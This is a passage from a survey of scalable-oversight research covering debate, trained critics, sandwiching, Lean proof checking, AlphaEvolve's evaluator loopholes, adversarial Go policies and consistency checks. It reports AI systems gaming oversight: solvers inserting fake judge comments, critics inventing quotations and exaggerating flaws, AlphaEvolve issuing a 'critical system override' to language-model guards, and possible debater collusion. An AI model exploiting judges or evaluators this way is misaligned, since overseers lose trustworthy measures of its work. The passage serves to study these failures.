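Experts help most when they can see the evidence. A nurse can recognise a wrong dose on the page, but a web designer can't tell from a screenshot what thousands of visitors will do. The relevant expertise can also be narrow. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked experts, most of them computer scientists, to rank AI-written research reports. The experts spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set of three and agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Hwang and colleagues conclude that such preferences are suited to comparing whole systems over many questions. To check whether a report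 is complete or its citations are sound, researchers need to ask about each point separately and choose experts who know the topic.

Checking specific claims makes a grade depend less on the grader's impression. In another part of the same study, the experts picked five to eight central claims from each report and checked whether the cited sources supported them. This kind of check would catch the invented statistics that Wen and colleagues' policies used to fool evaluators. It would be less likely to catch those policies selectively quoting real sentences from the passage, because every quotation would be accurate. To catch that, someone has to look for what the answer left out.

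## Debate and critique as help for a weaker judge

Someone with three minutes to read a long passage will rarely notice what a misleading argument about it leaves out. A second model that has read the whole passage could quote the missing sentence, and the person could check that quotation in seconds. Several proposals for scalable oversight, meaning methods that let a weaker overseer judge a stronger model's work, rely on flaws being easier to confirm than to find.

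### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the model that gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each model for winning. If one model recommends Bali for a holiday, the other can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first can reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of objections until it reaches a claim the judge can assess.

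A short debate can settle a question that is too big for the judge to check alone. Suppose a model claims there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. Its opponent asks how many are in each half of the range. The model must give two numbers that add up to 170, so at least one is false, and the opponent picks a false one to split next. After about ten halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge only has to check the addition and test one number, but the opponent has to know which half is wrong at every step.

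With perfect play, debate would let a judge with limited computing time settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with limited memory. A judge who checks answers directly can settle only problems in NP, which most researchers believe is a much smaller class. The original theory assumed that the honest debater had unrealistic computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions of debate in which the honest side needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with exponentially more.

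All of this assumes that, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds that models' skill at refuting arguments has to keep up with their skill at making them.

Irving and colleagues tested the assumption on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won on 88.9% of images, even though it had to beat every possible false digit. When the dishonest player didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest player won on 74.4%. But neither player could lie about a pixel, whereas a judge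 of written arguments can't assume that the evidence it sees is true.

### Trained critics

A simpler method keeps the human judge and adds one model that looks for faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained such a model, CriticGPT, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The researchers then didn't need to know every bug in the code to measure how often a reviewer caught the inserted ones.

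CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the models also reported more bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone and caught about as many real ones.

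McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic claimed to find a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Some of this difference must come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to. The critiques may also have persuaded some raters of faults that weren't there, and these answers had no known bugs to check the critiques against.

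The method assumes that if reviewers catch more bugs, a policy trained on their ratings will write better code. McAleese and colleagues did not test this, because it would have required training separate policies with and without the critic. They warn that a critic could remove some human biases and introduce others, which the policy would then learn to exploit.

### Sandwiching

To find out whether assistance works, researchers need to know when the assisted judge is wrong. Sandwiching experiments, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, use a model that is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then assess the result.

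*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version that used answer keys instead of the experts. Participants answered specialised exam questions, or had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words. They could question a chatbot that often made mistakes.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
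|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participant with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four participants with model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With a chatbot's help, Bowman's participants scored higher than the model and higher than they did unaided. But in a similar reading task, Wen and colleagues found that training a model made people's verdicts worse. The model's role probably explains much of the difference. Wen's models were rewarded for defending an answer, whereas Bowman's participants could ask for quotations, restart the conversation and check whether the chatbot gave the same answer again.

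Confidence was still a poor guide to accuracy. When the four participants' combined vote on an exam question was as confident as the scale allowed, it was right 81% of the time. The experiment was also easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked. In each group of five, Bowman and colleagues left out one participant who had done very well without help, which makes the benefit of assistance look larger than it would across all participants.

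*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who ask a model for software they can neither fully specify nor check. Sandwiching assumes that methods that help novices oversee a model experts can check will also help experts oversee a model nobody can check.

### Training against a critic

None of these experiments trained a policy against an assisted judge for long enough to see whether the policy would learn to exploit the judge anyway. Kenton and colleagues did, using the Gemini models described earlier, which hacked the reward when there was no critic. The same policy played both solver and critic, under different instructions. The solver wrote a solution to a mathematics problem, and the critic argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker judge, which stayed fixed during training, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was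 correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that the answer was correct, and the critic's was the share that it was incorrect.

The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results. To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let A be the number of right answers accepted, B right answers rejected, C wrong answers accepted and D wrong answers rejected. Then

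MCC = (AD − BC) / √[(A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)]

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 63 of them and 9 of the 30 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.61. If training leads it to accept 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.20. The share of correct verdicts falls much less, from 84% to 72%, because accepting nearly everything still gives mostly correct verdicts when most answers are right.

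Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. With one, it stayed stable for much longer and accuracy peaked slightly higher.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between training on the judge alone and training on true answers, or about 45%. This gain is small, and the reported 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak overstates the evidence for it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The calculation also pools only three runs without a critic and four with one.

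What happened after the peak matters more. Accuracy fell as training on the judge alone continued, but stayed near its peak with the critic. The researchers could find the 72.6% peak because they had the true answers. A developer without them would probably train past it and end up with a worse policy than the table suggests. If accuracy levels off instead, it matters much less when training stops. (Some of the delay may just reflect slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver.)

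Without a critic, the solver also learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. It did this in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%, while the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver didn't learn these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

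Kenton and colleagues also tried a version without a critic, in which they showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. The policy exploited this judge even faster, because the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness. Comparing two of the policy's own answers gives the judge no new information about where either goes wrong.

### When the critic exploits the judge

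The critic's reward is 1 − r whether or not the solution is right, so it gains as much from persuading the judge to reject a correct answer as from exposing a mistake. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. The successful runs limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words and penalised longer ones.

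Even with the limits, the critic used bold text and capitals to insist that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and it often did early in training but rarely by the end. Kenton and colleagues defend some of this by comparing the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible. Developers discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer, so a dishonest critic is acceptable if it makes the solver more accurate. But a limit tight enough to stop the exploitation may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error.

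Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that work, the solver's accuracy rose even though the critic learned to win with spurious critiques. Accuracy can rise in this situation because training favours answers that earn more reward than other answers to the same problem. Suppose the judge used to accept 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and spurious critiques cut these figures to 40% and 10%. The judge now rejects most right answers, but a right answer still earns four times as much as a wrong one on average. If the critic persuaded the judge to reject every answer, right and wrong answers would both earn nothing, and the solver would have nothing to learn from. An overseer therefore can't use the solver's reward to measure the quality of its answers,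 because the reward also depends on how persuasive the critic has become.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their starting model could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. The Gemini policy had room to improve as both solver and critic, and it could reason at length in private. We can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered, but both studies found that an unrestrained critic fools the judge.

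Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference.

In another test, the researchers used the true answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for that directly. Recognizing a wrong answer was apparently easier than convincing this judge that it was wrong, which is a problem for a method that relies on truth having an advantage in argument.

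### What the judge has to do with a critique

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critique improves a judge's verdicts. In five pairings, a stronger model solved programming problems or abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and a weaker model judged the solutions. They compared debate, in which a critic could object to the solution or agree with it, to consultancy, in which the stronger model argued for its own answer unopposed. They scored the judges by macro-F1, as in the rubric studies, and recorded how often judges that reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

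| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
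| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the last two rows could be due to chance. In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since that was true in all five pairings.

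Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the share of right answers it rejected hardly changed. Wrongly accepted answers are the errors that training exploits. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

Five pairings can't separate the two conditions from each other or from general ability, since the successful pairings also used the most capable models. The gain also depends on the instructions. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, adds a mathematics task and restates the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Kenton's weakened judge gained more from an extra round than the normal one did, which is hard to reconcile with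 the idea that weak judges benefit least. But that judge was a fairly capable model with its reasoning turned off, which may not behave like a model that never had the ability.

Elasky and colleagues measured only verdicts on fixed answers. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) used best-of-n as a less compute-intensive stand-in for training. The researchers drew 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but choosing the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference.

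That seems to conflict with Kenton's preliminary tests, in which a critic that didn't train alongside the solver did no better than having no critic. Best-of-n may hide the need for a trained critic, because only a solver in training can discover new ways around a fixed critic. Arcadia's main analysis also covered only 28 questions, and the researchers say they may not have optimized the solver hard enough for a better critic to matter.

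### Human judges

Debate can help human judges even when it doesn't help AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people without relevant expertise to choose which of two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments was true. One group then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending the true statement and the other the false one. The share of this group who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who heard from only one model, assigned to either side, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

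Debate corrected many misconceptions, but 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A vote weighted by the judges' confidence reached 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be chance.

Some earlier, more encouraging results came from reading tasks in which only the debaters could see the passage. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. In the earlier tests, debate may have helped partly by supplying quotations, which is useful but doesn't show that the judge got better at evaluating arguments.

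### A wider gap between judge and model

Engels and colleagues estimated how oversight fares as the overseen model pulls ahead. They had models of different strengths play four games, including debate and a game in which one model hides a flaw in code and another looks for it. Each model received separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight. As in chess, the overseer's chance of winning depends on the difference in ratings:

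P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((evader's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the chance is 50%. If the evader is 400 points ahead, the chance falls to 1/11, or about 9%. But the researchers took general ability from a public chatbot ranking, and a model that is 400 points ahead there may have a larger or smaller lead in a particular game.

At that general gap, they estimated success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% for hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company. The estimates assume the overseer can work through intermediate models, each overseeing the next, if that improves its chances. The debate rate is barely better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. It also can't be compared directly with the other rates, because a random player almost never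 wins those games.

More encouragingly, Engels and colleagues found that on a set of questions about common misconceptions, judges improved as general ability increased, while debaters hardly became more persuasive. This fits Wang's tentative finding that a judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the policy. But Engels and colleagues only prompted their debaters to win, without training them to. Training made Kenton's critic much better at swaying its judge, so ratings of untrained debaters probably understate the danger.

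Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong generalization, a different approach to the same gap, in 2023. They trained strong models on imperfect labels from weaker ones, hoping the labels would bring out abilities the strong models already had. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) lists it among the methods researchers have assessed by sandwiching. The result depends on what kind of errors the labels contain. If a weak labeller gets a random 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, the correct answer is still the most common label for every kind of question, and the strong model can learn to be right nearly always. But if the labeller is always wrong about one kind of question that makes up 20% of the total, a model that fits the labels perfectly will be wrong about that kind too. Irving and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that a model trained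 on human answers can improve on them only by removing unsystematic errors.

Kenton's run without a critic shows both effects, since the policy became more accurate than its judge before it learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) later combined the two approaches by using arguments from strong debaters to train the weak supervisor, whereas Kenton's judge never changed.

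### Tasks without known answers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with known answers, so the claim that debate also works on a research proposal or a treatment plan is an inference. Elasky and colleagues call this claim a hypothesis, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones when no objective answer exists.

A critic can end a mathematical dispute by pointing to a line where the arithmetic fails. But two doctors who agree on every fact about a patient might still disagree about which risk matters more, and no further objection would reduce that disagreement to something a layperson could check. Some arguments are also persuasive but too complicated for a judge to evaluate, which theorists call the problem of obfuscated arguments.

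In the mathematics experiments, some of the accuracy credited to debate may also have come from the judge's own work. Kenton's judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, so it could first solve the problem itself, which it couldn't do on an open-ended task. On the other hand, a final answer can be correct even when the reasoning is flawed, so honest criticism may have been less useful here than it would be on other tasks.

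For open-ended tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and using a stronger, separate judge to measure the results. That judge could share the training judge's blind spots, as the panels that approved the same wrong answers did. Debate also works only if both models are trying to win. Kenton and colleagues warn that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. If two debaters agreed on a false claim, the judge would have no objection to check.

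## Proofs, contests, later outcomes and consistency checks

Some checks don't depend on anyone's opinion of an answer, so a policy can't pass them by pleasing a judge. A sound proof checker rejects a faulty proof however persuasive the writing is, and a storm's path doesn't depend on how persuasively the forecast was written. But each of these checks tests something narrower than whether the answer is good.

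### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal proof spells out every step in enough detail for a computer to check it against the basic rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In Lean, a programming language built for this purpose, an author writes a theorem's statement and then its proof, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows.

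On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. No reference answer existed, because nobody had proved the conjecture before, and nobody could read the whole proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it runs to about 17 million lines of code and that written versions filled more than 250,000 pages.

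Mathematicians who use Lean still needed only a day to certify it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, gives four reasons for their confidence:

1. The formal statement says what the Riemann hypothesis says. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same result.
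3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof. They worked from an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof came out, so nobody could have written the statement to fit the proof.

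An author can also cheat in Lean by declaring the desired theorem an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Rubinstein ruled this out in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* by listing every axiom the main theorems depend on and finding only Lean's three standard ones. A second, independently written kernel then checked all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results behind those theorems and found no errors.

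The kernel is software, so a bug in it could let a false proof through. Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models helped people find several such bugs in 2026, in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Running many checkers helps because they are unlikely to share a programming mistake, but a flaw in Lean's logic could affect them all. To address this, two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof have a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can never accept a false proof. AI agents might also look for kernel bugs instead of proving theorems, but Breitner has so far not seen one try this unless told to.

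Since a sound proof checker accepts no wrong answers, its pass rate can't exceed the policy's accuracy, however much the policy is trained. The pass rate can be lower, because a correct argument doesn't pass if nobody has managed to write it in Lean.

### Why someone must still read the statement

A checker confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, which may differ from the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

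That slip is fairly harmless because no proof of a false statement will compile. A slip that makes the theorem easy is worse. Suppose the formal version required all the numbers to be positive but also mistakenly required c to be smaller than a. Then aⁿ alone would exceed cⁿ, and a one-line proof would pass every checker. A policy rewarded for any compiling proof of a statement labelled "Fermat's Last Theorem" would gain reward by finding that proof.

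Mismatches between papers and their Lean code are common enough to matter. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered everything, so the mismatches would mislead only readers who assumed that it did.

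Reading the statement can also be a large job. The company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had met nobody who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because human experts had already checked the definitions it needs.

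A formal proof also doesn't show that the explanation that comes with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty argument for a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the proof compiled.

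Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper requires control of four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves less. They say only that the Lean code can't show that the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong.

An overseer who wants to understand a result therefore needs more than a certificate. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, written with AI help, reached 265 pages within two days but still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Readable text is also harder to certify. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres notes that about eight hours later,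 Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

### Numerical scores under a search program

Many mathematical problems ask for an object that does well on some measure, such as the largest shape that fits through a corridor. A program can compute the score, but the score is not as reliable as a proof. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) show why in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, an evaluator scores what each program produces, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round.

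Many of AlphaEvolve's gains were real. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23 of 67 problems and matched it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But the researchers also encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the evaluator. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere.

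For example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is zero at all of those points, but it is negative everywhere between them. A finer grid would catch this function, but a longer search might find another that passes the finer test too.

The researchers closed some loopholes by hand. In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to arrange infinitely long cylinders of equal radius so that each touched all the others. Two nearly parallel cylinders may come closest at a point extremely far away, where rounding errors could make a near miss look like contact. The evaluator therefore counted only contacts inside a cube 100 units wide. For seven cylinders, the total error fell to around 10⁻²³, which is strong evidence that such an arrangement exists but not a proof. For eight, the error never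 fell below 0.003.

Another remedy is to compute a conservative bound. AlphaEvolve searched for the largest solid "sofa" that could pass through a three-dimensional corridor with two turns. The best earlier candidates had estimated volumes of 1.739 and 1.770. The researchers estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's sofa at 1.84, then split it into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole way through. This proved a volume of at least 1.81, so the improvement doesn't depend on the 1.84 estimate.

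The evaluator was weakest when it contained a language model. In one puzzle, three guards stand before three doors with prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one is truthful only about the first door. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that in theory guarantees the $110, but it won only $83 on average because the guards were played by cheap language models that often misunderstood the convoluted questions. Rewording the questions raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then turned to manipulation, and its final strategy won $110 every time by announcing a "critical system override" and ordering the guard to tell the truth.

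A guard who followed the rules and always lied would have ignored that order. The $83 strategy solved the puzzle and the $110 strategy didn't, so an overseer who picked the higher score would have discarded the correct answer.

A sound evaluator can also be too narrow. In a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants had to cover a grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. AlphaEvolve was prompted to handle grids of every size, but the evaluator scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares. The scores were accurate for those sizes, where AlphaEvolve found the best possible tilings, but they didn't reflect its inconsistent results on other sizes.

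Sometimes the search showed that the reference was wrong. In a problem about polynomials, the researchers believed they knew the exact range of values for which an inequality held, and expected AlphaEvolve to find counterexamples for all other values. For some of those values, it couldn't find any. The researchers then noticed that they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions, and another mathematician later proved the corrected inequalities. If the evaluator had been exploitable, the search might have appeared to confirm their mistake.

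*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later study that used AlphaEvolve, leaves mathematicians to make the score reflect the intended problem and to prove that a pattern holds beyond the cases tested. Lean can check the proof, but it can't check whether the score reflects the intended problem, for the same reason that it can't check whether a formal statement is the intended one.

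### Contests and the opponents that expose them

The rules of Go determine who wins, so no one has to judge style or reasoning. By that standard, KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is far better than any human. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games when it ran at superhuman settings. Training these opponents took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

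Each adversary trained only against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned KataGo's weaknesses and little else. The best one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring without KataGo detecting the threat. Letting KataGo search ten million positions per move lowered the adversary's win rate, but only to 72%.

An earlier adversary exploited the scoring by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too soon. This ended the game while a few of the adversary's stones were still in KataGo's territory. Under the computer rules KataGo used, those stones cancelled the territory's points. The adversary won 99.9% of these games after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget.

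Both adversaries beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs. A rating system that gives each player one number can't represent this cycle, and neither can a reward model that gives each answer one score. An overseer who knew only that a new program had beaten KataGo 97% of the time would have thought it was the best Go player in the world until they saw it play a few games against amateurs.

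KataGo's superiority over human players was real, since it had not been trained to exploit any particular human's weaknesses. But its average strength did not reveal its vulnerability to adversarial opponents. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three later defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and none removed the vulnerability.

KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest defence, adding positions from the attack to the training games. The December 2023 version never lost to the original adversary. The researchers then trained a new adversary that won 91% of games with a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. Training this adversary took 6% as much computing as training KataGo. A retrained version of the ring attack also won 56% of games against the May 2024 KataGo, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

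For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained on. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train KataGo, won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, and the new program also lost to ring attacks.

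If Tseng and colleagues had tested the second defence only against known adversaries, they would have concluded that it worked. Go favours the defender, because the rules are fixed, an attacker can only place stones or pass, and amateurs easily learn to avoid the trap. A language model that answers open-ended questions has far more ways to fail, so its high win rate against experts on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of how well it will do on prompts chosen to make it fail.

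### Waiting for the outcome

Some answers are predictions, which can be checked against what later happens. Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), compared Google DeepMind's hurricane model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. Through September 6 of the 2026 season, the model had predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30% at five days ahead. If an official forecast missed by 300 kilometres, a forecast 30% better would have missed by 210. The model predicted storm strength about as accurately as the official forecasts did.

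The forecasters' work was the reference here, and the model outscored it. Exploitation is hard to imagine because the score is the distance between the forecast and where the storm went, and the storm had not yet gone there when the model made its forecast. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), the center ranks DeepMind's model among its best tools, so the official forecasts may already have drawn on it.

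Part of one season contains few storms, though, and the average is weak evidence of how the model would handle a rare storm that behaves unlike earlier ones. Predicting tracks better also doesn't make the model better at everything a forecaster does, such as deciding how to word a warning.

An outcome is a good check only if it is the one the overseers want. OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update measured whether users liked the answers, and the model did well because it was sycophantic.

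*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's, so it depends partly on opinion. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

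These scores still depend on someone's judgment of the work, so they could contain some of the same errors as GDPval's. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, while the newer GPT-6 Astra matched the professional on only about a fifth of the freelance projects. The two benchmarks use different tasks and standards, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

Research ideas can also have measurable outcomes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. As on *TasteVal*, the agents could try an idea and measure its effect, so they didn't need to guess which ideas experts would like.

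These were the best of the agents' methods, so some of their lead could be luck unless they were compared on held-out questions, which the agents never used during development. Even held-out questions won't reveal an error in the measure. For instance, if the measure of sycophancy counted only praise, a method that replaced praise with subtler agreement would also score well on new questions. The result also comes from small models and failures that researchers already know how to measure, and it may not extend to failures that nobody can yet measure.

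### Catching errors without knowing the answer

When overseers can't verify an answer or wait for the outcome, they can ask the model related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) formalize this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If the questions x₁, x₂, … satisfy a relation P, then their true answers y₁, y₂, … must satisfy a relation Q, even though nobody knows the true answers. If the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong.

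Suppose a model gives a football team a 30% chance of winning the World Cup and a 25% chance of reaching the final. A team can't win without reaching the final, so the first probability should never exceed the second. If the model bought and sold bets at prices set by its forecasts, someone could profit from the mistake. They would pay the model 25 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the team reaches the final, and charge it 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the team wins the tournament. They would make at least 5 cents whatever the result.

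| Result | Received on the ticket bought | Paid on the ticket sold | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team wins the final | $1 | $1 | $0.05 |
| The team loses the final | $1 | $0 | $1.05 |
| The team misses the final | $0 | $0 | $0.05 |

The inconsistency also sets a minimum on the error. Since the true probabilities must be in the right order, the errors in the two forecasts add up to at least 5 percentage points. At least one forecast must therefore be off by 2.5 points or more, though the check doesn't show which.

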